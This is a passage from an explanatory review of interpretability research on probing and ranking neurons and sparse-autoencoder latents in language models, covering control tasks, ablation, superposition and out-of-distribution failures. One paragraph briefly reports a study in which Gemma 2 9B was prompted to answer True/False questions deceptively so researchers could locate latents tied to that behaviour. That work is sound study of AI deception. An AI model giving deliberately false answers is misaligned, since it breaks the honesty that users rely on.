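Each method puts a different unit first. Probeless picks unit 1, which has the largest values. The weight ranking picks unit 3, because a unit with tiny values needs a large weight to affect the total. In practice, the penalties would shrink a weight of 30, so the rankings would disagree less. The Gaussian ranking picks unit 2, the best predictor. Multiplying each weight by the difference between averages gives 4, 16 and 9. These products rank the units in the same order as their accuracies, so the weights are misleading here only because they ignore scale.

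Redundant units make the two methods disagree in a different way. Suppose unit 3 were a near-copy of unit 2. A probe with a light penalty on squared weights would split the weight of 8 between them, leaving each with 4, still more than unit 1's weight of 1. The two copies would then rank highest by weight, but their combined error rate (2.3%) would be about the same as that of one alone. The Gaussian search would choose unit 2 and then unit 1, because the copy adds almost nothing, and the error rate would fall to 1.3%.

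### The 156 configurations

Antverg and Belinkov took 768-unit word vectors from layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. The words came from annotated sentences in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. The 13 attributes included number, gender, tense, case and part of speech. Not every attribute was available in every language, which left 52 language-attribute pairs, or 156 configurations across the three layers.

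They used each ranking in its normal order and in reverse, and added a random ranking, for seven in total. For each ranking, they trained a linear and a Gaussian classifier on the top units, up to 150 of them. They therefore tested every ranking with at least one classifier that they had not used to produce it.

In every configuration, the three methods' top 100 units had more in common than the 1.7 units that three random sets of 100 would share on average. Probeless was also consistent across languages, with 70 units shared between its top 100 for number in Spanish and in French, against 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian ranking was rarely this consistent, which Antverg and Belinkov consider a possible weakness. Redundancy could also explain this inconsistency. If several units are nearly interchangeable, small differences in the data decide which one the greedy search picks, and it then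 passes over the others.

### When a reversed ranking wins

Before this study, researchers usually evaluated a ranking with the same kind of probe that had produced it. For example, Durrani and colleagues kept the top fifth of BERT's units, set the rest to zero and measured how well their probe identified parts of speech. The probe scored 90% with these units and 28% with a random fifth. But they did not retrain it, so the units with large weights were almost certain to affect its score.

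Random units do much better when the classifier is trained on them alone. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, trained a new classifier on each set of BERT units to recognise one part of speech at a time, a task on which guessing scores 50%. With 30 units, a random set averaged 81%, and the sets from four ranking methods averaged 91% to 95%. With 100 units, the random set reached 92%, and the ranked sets reached 95% to 98%.

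In almost half of Antverg and Belinkov's configurations, the rankings performed as hoped, with all those in normal order beating the random ranking and the random ranking beating all the reversed ones, whichever classifier used them. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of units. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear classifier did with its own ranking. In other configurations, the Gaussian classifier failed because few or none of the informative units were normally distributed. Its accuracy could fall as it received more units, sometimes below the majority baseline, and the linear classifier beat it even when using random or reversed rankings.

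A researcher who tested each method with its own classifier would misread both cases. If the Gaussian method scored higher, the researcher would take that as evidence that it finds better units, even though its classifier would also have scored higher with bad units.

The remedy is to compare rankings using the same classifier. For small sets of units, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with the ranking from its own weights. For larger sets, its own ranking was better, and Probeless usually did worse than both. The Gaussian method's advantage on small sets makes sense because it chooses its first unit by testing every unit individually, which is close to Ryskina and Knight's method for evenness.

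### Random labels for words

The Gaussian classifier could succeed with poorly chosen units partly because it memorised words. Test sentences contain many of the same words as training sentences, so a classifier that recognises "the" can recall its part of speech without using any grammatical information in the vector.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task, the random-label check that Belinkov describes. For part of speech, Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, with common tags drawn more often, so every occurrence of "dog" might be labeled an adverb. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

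They tried this on ELMo, a language model from before BERT. A linear probe predicted the real tags with 97.2% accuracy and the random ones with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 20 on the random ones, which a probe can learn only by memorising. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

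A control task differs from shuffling the labels among the examples because each word keeps its random label in the test sentences, so memorising the labels improves test accuracy. Memorisation could not help Ryskina and Knight's classifiers in this way, because none of the integers in the test range appeared in training.

In Antverg and Belinkov's study, the Gaussian classifier was less selective than the linear one in every configuration and with every ranking once the classifiers used more than a certain number of units. Many of the cases in which the Gaussian classifier did better with badly chosen units involved part of speech. Words such as pronouns and determiners form small, closed groups that a classifier can easily memorise.

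A probe that uses fewer units can memorise less. When Durrani and colleagues cut the input from all 9,984 units in BERT's layers to the 400 highest-ranked, accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 96.0% to 95.9%, while selectivity rose from 14.5 to 31.7. A probe on one unit can memorise very little, so its high scores are more likely to come from luck in the search or from a proxy than from memorising.

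*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. This is a fair objection to using selectivity to measure how much grammar a vector contains. It applies less to Antverg and Belinkov, who used selectivity to test whether one classifier was better at memorising than another.

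Fan and colleagues tried to avoid classifiers by ranking six methods on how well their top units agreed with those of the other methods. Probeless agreed most and the Gaussian method least. But agreement is a doubtful test. Two of the six methods differ only by a penalty term and shared up to 64% of their top units, so some of their agreement comes from their similarity, a risk that Fan and colleagues acknowledge. In the near-copy example, the Gaussian search would also score lower for skipping a redundant unit, even though its pair of units predicts tense better. And because all six methods look for encoded information, they could agree on units that the model never uses.

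### Ablation and translation

To find out which units the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov altered the highest-ranked units in the vector of each word that has the attribute, at the chosen layer, and checked which word the model then predicted in that position. The sentences have no blanks, so without a change the model normally predicts the word that is already there.

They changed the units in two ways. Ablation sets them to zero. Translation moves them towards the average for a different label. To turn a masculine word into a feminine one, it adds

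α × (feminine average − masculine average)

to each selected unit, where α falls from 8 for the highest-ranked unit to 0 for the lowest.

An intervention should change only the attribute in question, so Antverg and Belinkov also counted how often the prediction had the "correct lemma, wrong value" (a lemma is a word's dictionary form). For tense, a change from "makes" to "made" counts, but a change from "makes" to "prepared" does not. They used spaCy, a language-processing program, to identify the lemmas and grammatical values, which limited these experiments to English, Spanish and French.

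The contrast between translation and ablation is clearest for Spanish gender at layer 2, with the top 50 units from Probeless. Translation made the model predict a wrong word 49% of the time. In 37% of all predictions, the lemma was correct but the gender was wrong, so about three quarters of the errors were of the intended kind. Ablating the same units produced errors 1% of the time and never changed the gender alone.

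In most configurations, ablating about 400 of the 768 units at layer 2 had no effect on the output. With 600 or 700 ablated, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. Redundancy probably explains much of this, since the remaining units can still indicate the gender. Also, ablation sets a unit to zero, which isn't its feminine value, so there is no reason to expect a feminine word.

Ablation can have large effects elsewhere in a network. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports disabling 5,228 neurons selected for grammar, 1.1% of those in a 32-layer model. This changed the part of speech of the next predicted word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the same number of random neurons were disabled in each layer. The grammar neurons were spread over all the layers, which leaves later layers less opportunity to compensate. But the measure does not require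 the rest of the prediction to stay the same, so some of these changes could come from general damage to the model.

### The best ranking for prediction was the worst for changing words

The next table gives results for translation at layer 2. Each percentage is the share of predictions with the correct lemma and the wrong value, measured at the point where adding more units stopped helping much. That number of units is in brackets.

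| Attribute | Weight ranking | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 19% (110) | 9% (150) | 25% (60) |
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |

Across all three layers and eight combinations of language and attribute, Probeless had the highest percentage in 19 of 24 cases and the weight ranking in the other five. Probeless had a smaller lead in XLM-R, another multilingual model, where it was highest in 11 cases, the weight ranking was highest in eight, and the two tied in five. The Gaussian ranking, the best for small probes, was never highest in either model.

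A unit chosen for its accuracy may therefore be a poor choice for changing the model's output, and a less accurate unit may work better. The evidence comes from sets of ten or more units, so applying it to a single unit is an extrapolation.

The experiment also favours Probeless in a way that resembles the first pitfall. Translation moves each unit in proportion to the difference between its class averages, and Probeless selects the units with the largest difference. In the invented table, Probeless's first choice would move by 8 × 4 = 32, while the first choice by weight would move by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. Some of Probeless's advantage could come from moving units further, which would also help explain why it caused more errors of other kinds.

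A study with current models controls for this. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions that all disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. Their directions have the form

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. When λ is close to zero, this is the direction that the best linear probe uses. When λ is very large, it is the difference between averages. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, the directions that changed the output most were nearer the difference between averages than the best probes were, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

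For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference between averages. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect, so a good probe is not always a poor way to change a model. These results concern directions rather than rankings of units, but they suggest that larger steps do not entirely explain the advantage of Probeless.

The three-unit table shows why. The difference between averages is (4, 2, 0.3), with a length of about 4.5. A push of the same length along the probe's weights, (1, 8, 30), would move unit 3 by 4.3, or 43 times its standard deviation, and unit 1 by only 0.14. The result would be unlike any real verb's vector, and the later layers have learned to process only vectors that the earlier layers produce.

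### Newer evidence on encoded and used information

Different ranking methods still select different neurons in current models. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares a new method for finding language-specific neurons with an older one. In the first six layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the older method selects 199 neurons and the new one selects 143, but only 45 neurons are in both sets.

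Recent work on sparse autoencoders has also examined the gap between what a unit predicts and how the model uses it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored latents in Gemma 2 on how well they match words in the input and how strongly they promote the corresponding words in the output. Few scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 responds to "primary", but increasing it moderately had no useful effect on the text, and increasing it a lot made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 does not respond to the word "hair" but can make the model write about hair. Dropping the latents with low output scores raised the steering score of Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

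*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) ranked latents in two ways for a task in which Gemma 2 9B had to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. One ranking measured how closely each latent's direction matched a probe's weights, and the other measured how sensitive the model's answer was to the latent. The top 100 latents in each ranking included 12 that appeared in both. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random latents changed 1%. The gap narrowed to 12% against 9% when the researchers chose latents on half the statements and tested them on the other half.

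Scale again explains part of the problem. The probe ranking doesn't reflect how active each latent is, just as the weight of 30 in the invented table doesn't reflect how small unit 3's values are. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the latents they selected for the probe changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for those chosen by the original ranking.

Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that the model normally uses what the researcher changed. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a latent in a small model, Pythia-70M, that strongly promoted plural verbs when they switched it on. In a phrase such as "the men that the dog bites", the next verb should agree with "men". But the latent's ordinary values followed the number of the nearer noun, "dog", so the model could not have been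 using it for that agreement. They recommend checking before any intervention that a unit's values are clearly different in the contexts where it is supposed to matter. The translation intervention in multilingual BERT needs the same check, because it moves the top-ranked unit by eight times the normal difference between labels.

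## Neurons for sentiment, French and article titles

The best-known single unit in a language model tracks whether a review is favourable. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported it in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They found it in a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units, which they trained for about a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained the model only to predict the next byte of text (roughly the next character), without sentiment labels.

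### How an L1 penalty picks out a unit

Radford and colleagues ran labelled texts through the model, recorded the values of all 4,096 units at the end of each text, and trained a logistic regression on them. They penalised the absolute size of the weights (an L1 penalty), which worked better than the more common penalty on squared weights (L2) when labelled examples were scarce. The L1 penalty's advantage suggested that most of the units were irrelevant to the task. They then compared how much each unit contributed to the classifiers on various datasets, and one unit stood out.

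An invented example shows why an L1 penalty helps. Suppose unit A differs by 2 on average between positive and negative reviews, ten other units differ by 0.2 each, and the probe must separate the classes by 4. A weight of 2 on unit A is enough, and its L1 penalty is 2. Using only the other ten units would take a weight of 2 on each, for a penalty of 20. Minimizing the L1 penalty therefore puts all the weight on A. Minimizing an L2 penalty instead gives A a weight of about 1.8 and each of the others about 0.18, so A stands out less.

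For the same reason, an L1 penalty can leave out a good unit. If unit B differs by 1.9, the penalty still puts all the weight on A and none on B, although B would make almost as good a sentiment unit. An L2 penalty would give the two units nearly equal weights.

### One unit against 4,096

A single threshold on the sentiment unit classified 92.30% of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. Luck in the search cannot explain the single unit's accuracy, because if all 4,096 units classified reviews at random, the best would be right on only about 51% of the 25,000 reviews in IMDb's labelled training set.

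The small gap suggests that the other 4,095 units add little to what this one provides about sentiment. Radford and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that this unit holds almost all the model's information about sentiment, but the others could still contain much of the same information, as unit B does in the example. A researcher could check by removing the sentiment unit and training a new probe on the rest, but Radford and colleagues reported no such test. Accuracy near 50% would confirm their conclusion, while accuracy near 90% would mean that the unit is only the most convenient of many places to read sentiment. Redundancy of this kind is common in other networks, where a few hundred randomly chosen neurons can predict a property as well as a whole layer does.

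Radford and colleagues also tried the model on Yelp reviews of businesses. A probe on the whole vector scored 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only counts of short word sequences. The probe's accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled reviews, and ten thousand times as many raised it by only a little over 1%. They suggested that a model trained on product reviews had learned little about hospitality, location or atmosphere. The probe could also have levelled off early if it relied mainly on one unit, since a single threshold takes few examples to fit. But they gave no Yelp score for the unit alone, so how well it transfers by itself is unknown.

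The strongest evidence for the unit comes from an intervention in which Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1 or −1 while the model generated new reviews. The reviews were favourable at 1 and mostly complaints at −1, although one of the complaints opened with "Great little item". The researchers suggested that such lapses reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The effect is clear in the five reviews they printed for each setting, but they did not measure how often the sentiment came out as intended.

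### Sparse probes and the French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues searched for single neurons more systematically. They tested over 100 properties, including the language of a text, parts of speech and facts about people, in seven Pythia Transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their "sparse probes" are linear classifiers that can use at most k neurons, with k between 1 and 256. Setting k to 1 locates the best single neuron, and raising k shows how much the others add. For small k, they used an algorithm that can prove it has found the best possible set, though only from a shortlist of neurons whose average activations differed greatly between classes.

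To find neurons for a language, they averaged each neuron's activations over passages from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. They also checked the activations on each token (a word or part of a word), because a neuron for French and a neuron for only French nouns would both have higher averages on French passages. One neuron was active on French text in general and rarely on anything else.

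Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% on French text. Removing one such neuron from the largest model raised it by only 0.2%. The loss on text in other languages barely changed. From the smallest model to the largest, the effect shrank about 40-fold while the number of neurons grew about 44-fold, from about 12,000 to about 524,000. The effect probably shrank because larger models spread the processing of French over more neurons. A neuron can therefore identify French very accurately and still have little effect on the model's predictions.

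Context neurons of this kind may help a model interpret ambiguous tokens. For example, many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in a Pythia model is active on it only in Go code. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

Even the French neuron is hard to label exactly. It also fires on French names in non-French text, so "associated with France" might be a better description. Gurnee and colleagues point out that it could also respond to some very rare property that a random sample of text would probably miss.

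### How easy negatives produce the wrong name

One of their neurons predicted whether a token belonged to the title of a scientific paper, with an F1 score above 0.95. But paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations and section titles for the rest, so the neuron detected headings in general.

The score was misleading because of the negative examples, the tokens without the property. Researchers usually draw them at random, and few random tokens come from section titles. Precision depends on how common the property is among the examples:

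precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of examples with the property, r is the recall, and f is the share of negatives on which the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires on every title token and on every section-title token, and section titles make up 1% of the negatives. Then r is 1 and f is 0.01:

| Examples | Share from titles | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced dataset | 50% | 99% | 0.995 |
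| Ordinary text | 0.5% | 33% | 0.50 |

The neuron behaves the same way in both rows. As with any proxy, a fresh test set with the same balance would also give a high score. Adding many section titles to the negatives would lower the score and reveal the mistake.

Different negatives rule out different labels. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a search for a "politician" neuron. If the negatives are other people's names, a neuron for anything political will score well. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron for people in general will score well, since few random tokens refer to people. A dataset that includes both other people's names and political terms such as "the Democratic Party" can rule out both alternatives.

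The researchers had the same problem with athletes. Some neurons fired on the names of athletes in a particular sport, and a dataset of names would have supported that label. When the researchers calculated each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most responded to all sorts of words about the sport, and that the supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

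### What precision and recall add

When a neuron's F1 score is mediocre, precision and recall can show how its label is wrong. If recall is high but precision is low, the neuron fires on nearly all the intended examples and on many others, so it may represent something broader than the label. If precision is high but recall is low, it may represent something narrower.

In the largest Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found one neuron that was broader than its label and one that was narrower. The first, found in a search for passive verbs, fired on all of them but also on nearby prepositions and on some past participles that describe nouns. The second turned up in a search for verbs and fired on most of them, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category. Accuracy alone would have shown that the labels were imperfect, but not how.

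### Compound words and superposition

A neuron may also have high recall and low precision because it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues found many polysemantic neurons when they looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, including "social security" and "prime factors". As negative examples, they used phrases that share one of the two words, such as "social media" or "national security". Many individual neurons separated the compound from these negatives almost perfectly, but in a much larger sample of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

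Looking at the strongest activations would not have solved the problem. One neuron in the smallest model fires on "prime factors", among many other phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those 20 examples might have called it a German neuron.

Polysemantic neurons can still identify a phrase together. In this invented example, each phrase activates a different pair of neurons:

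| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| prime factors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| black hole | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| hot dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| red tape | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| trial balloon | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron A fires on three of the six phrases, so it detects "social security" with 100% recall and 33% precision. The sum of A and B exceeds 1.5 only for "social security". In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the sum of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other word combinations that Gurnee and colleagues observed.

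Four neurons represent six phrases here. This is superposition, the representation of more features than there are units. If each phrase had a different set of three neurons, 100 neurons could represent 161,700 phrases, though noise would make many of them hard to tell apart. This works for phrases because only one of them can end at a given token. If "social security" and "trial balloon" could occur in the same place, together they would activate all four neurons, and so would "prime factors" and "red tape", so the two pairs would be indistinguishable. Gurnee and colleagues found signs in the models' weights that the first quarter of the layers uses superposition much more than the rest.

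*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a network has two features, x and y, and two neurons, with values x + y and x − y. Both neurons respond to both features because the feature directions do not match the neuron axes, but there is no superposition because the network has no more features than neurons.

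### When one neuron scores badly and several score well

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a poor score for k = 1 and a good one for a larger k can have several causes. One is superposition, and another is a union, in which separate neurons represent narrower versions of the property, such as a neuron for each sport instead of one for all athletes. The property can also be a composition of others, so a model could represent living female soccer players with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer". The researchers found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive.

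A further possibility, familiar from the embeddings of even integers, is that many units each carry a weak signal. Simple versions of the four cases give different results for the best single neuron:

| Cause | Invented example | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | "social security" in the previous table | 33% | 100% |
| Union | athletes, with five equally common sports | 100% | 20% |
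| Composition | half the people living, half female, a fifth soccer players | 25% | 100% |
| Many weak signals | evenness spread equally over 100 noisy units | 62% | 62% |

Researchers can also distinguish a union from superposition by checking which neurons are active together. A typical athlete activates only one of the sport neurons, whereas a phrase represented in superposition activates its neurons at the same time. This test does not separate superposition from composition, because "living", "female" and "soccer" are also active together. To distinguish those two, a researcher has to find out what each neuron responds to on its own.

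Larger models may more often represent a feature as a union of several more specific neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting in online posts. The best single-neuron score for capital letters would then be lower in the larger model, even though that model represents capital letters in more detail.

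These distinctions also apply to the unit from FastText without digit fragments that scored 0.59 for evenness. A unit that was high only for integers ending in 4 would score 0.60, because it would correctly classify all the odd integers and a fifth of the even ones. A noisy unit with a weak signal for every integer could score the same. The first would have a precision of 100% and the second about 60%, but Ryskina and Knight report only accuracy.

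### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers looked for other units because some neurons are polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) described the neuron as the most natural unit of computation but a poor one for human understanding. It gave the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders became the usual alternative, but several studies from 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too soon.

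Arora and colleagues tested how few neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They chose a set of neurons, called a circuit, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. They then measured how strongly the model still preferred "are" to "is" after "The parents", for example. The circuit's faithfulness is

(preference with the circuit − preference with no neurons) / (preference of the full model − preference with no neurons)

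where "no neurons" means that every neuron has its average value. A perfect circuit scores 1. They chose the circuits on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and scored them on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and averaging only those neurons removed nearly all of the preference.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than sparse autoencoders partly because researchers measured the output of the whole layer, after a weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this step and got circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, which closed the remaining gap.

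The result shows that a researcher who wants to explain one behaviour may have only a few hundred neurons to study. Each neuron in such a small circuit may still have several meanings. In the invented table, two polysemantic neurons were enough to identify "social security".

### The claim that most neurons have one job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

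On this view, much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that come to detect additional, associated features during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron in Inception v1 responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

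The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict judge might count these as separate jobs. Someone who sees a list of activations can also often invent a link between them. A useful control would be to give judges lists that mix the activations of two neurons and see how often they still find a single job.

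Descriptions that predict new activations provide better evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave them to a judge model, which distinguished text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is easy to distinguish. The description "titles of scientific papers" would probably pass the same test for Gurnee and colleagues' heading neuron, because random text contains few section titles.

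Another test by Tigges and colleagues is harder to pass with a wrong label. They removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model predicted token by token from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They also found that most neurons have either a single role or one dominant role, though some are polysemantic.

### What a neuron adds to the output

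A neuron can fire on unrelated inputs and still have the same effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on prompts about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and prompts about the author of a Gospel (John). In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name. In a probe for Gospels, this neuron would have low precision, and a researcher who looked only at its inputs would call it polysemantic.

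In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Part of this consistency comes from the architecture, because a hidden-layer neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Context can change only the size and sign of what the neuron adds. The more informative finding is that the vector itself rarely combines unrelated concepts.

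Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of them related to the fact. Individual neurons can therefore be easy to interpret even when none of them carries the fact alone.

### Objections and remaining tests

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that more than 99.99% of what goes on inside the leading models is still a mystery to researchers. His objection could hold even if a high share of neurons are legible, because knowing what each neuron responds to is only a small step towards knowing how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

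In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how that problem grows with scale. For each of 23 models, it counted how many of the most active neurons had to be kept per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. A full account of a single prediction would therefore involve far more neurons in a larger model. The group has not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one job.

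Older image models provide some evidence against using neurons as the units of explanation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, a network from 2012, and finds that the components give more complete explanations that are easier to understand. This may be consistent with Cammarata's results. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1, but judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret after retraining the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same.

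A neuron that is easy to interpret is still not necessarily the best detector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons without labelled examples, based on their descriptions, the passages that activate them most, and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

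## Sparse-autoencoder latents that fit the training data and fail elsewhere

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the usual alternative to single neurons, has an encoder, which turns a vector x from a language model into a much longer list of latents f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from the latents:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices of weights, b and c are biases, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. In the basic design, training minimises

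|x − x̂|² + λ Σfᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity, so only a few latents are active for any one input. Each latent has its own column in D, the direction it adds to the rebuilt vector when active.

Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, contains more than 400 SAEs, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Their dictionaries (sets of latents) range from about 16,000 latents to a million. Researchers hope that each latent represents one concept, so when they want a detector for some property, they naturally look for a single latent that matches it.

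### One latent out of 131,000

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the researchers ran such searches on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They passed Gemma 2 9B's vector at the last token of each text through an SAE, then shortlisted the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes in the training texts. For an SAE with 131,000 latents, they fitted a one-latent probe to each of the top 128 and had GPT-4o describe the best latent.

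They do not say whether they picked the best of the 128 latents on validation data or on test data, and the AUCs they list come from the test data. If they picked on test data, the scores are inflated, but usually not by much, because the shortlist came from the training texts and only the final choice among the 128 could benefit from luck in the test set. The best of 128 uninformative latents would have an AUC of about 0.54 on a balanced test set of average size (1,945 examples) and about 0.66 on the smallest test sets (100 examples). Most of the reported scores are too high to be due to luck.

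### The living-room latent

One of the tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in English text. Latent 122774 did this almost perfectly, with a test AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 other languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it did not fire on the French one.

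A latent that stayed at zero on every French text would have an AUC of 0.5. This latent's AUC is 0.64, so some of the French texts probably still activate it. For example, it would have that AUC if it fired on 28% of the French texts with the phrase and on none of the others.

More English test data could not have revealed the problem, because a detector for living rooms and a detector for the English words "living room" give almost the same answers on English text. GPT-4o's description of the latent mentions living rooms and parlours but no language, so it doesn't reveal the problem either. Only a different kind of example could reveal it, as with Ryskina and Knight's larger integers.

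The researchers also scored other latents from the shortlist for this task. These are five of the eight they examined:

| Latent | Description, shortened | AUC in English (validation) | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122774 | living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 40168 | technical terms in computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 98707 | indoor spaces and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
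| 7498 | locations within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 51330 | laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The English scores predict the French scores poorly. The second-best latent in English does no better than chance in French, and the other four have scores too close to rank with only 300 French texts. The laboratory latent has the highest French score, although a language model ranked its description last of the eight for relevance. The researchers did not find out why.

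A probe on all eight latents had a French AUC 0.024 lower than a probe on latent 122774 alone. The study included seven other changes of this kind, such as replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and logistic regression on the model's whole vector usually did better on them than an SAE probe.

### Numbers, full stops and text length

Some latents score well because the two classes differ in a way unrelated to the question. For headlines published during the Obama administration, the best latent was 10555, with an AUC of 0.782. GPT-4o described it as responding to strings of numbers. The researchers listed it as potentially spurious but did not trace what it detects in the headlines.

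The description may also be wrong. The best latent for places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The researchers trust the score and conclude that the latent responds to Italian things. When a description doesn't fit the task, either the description or the score could be misleading, and only checking the examples can show which.

The researchers checked the examples for latent 105150, which separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. It fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In this dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and the probes used only the vector at the last token. A probe on the whole vector had an AUC of 0.975, but it had learned the same shortcut, since it was most active on punctuation when run on 2.8 million tokens of general text.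 Using more units therefore does not protect against a proxy. Trimming the endings of all the texts and seeing how much of each score remains would be a better test.

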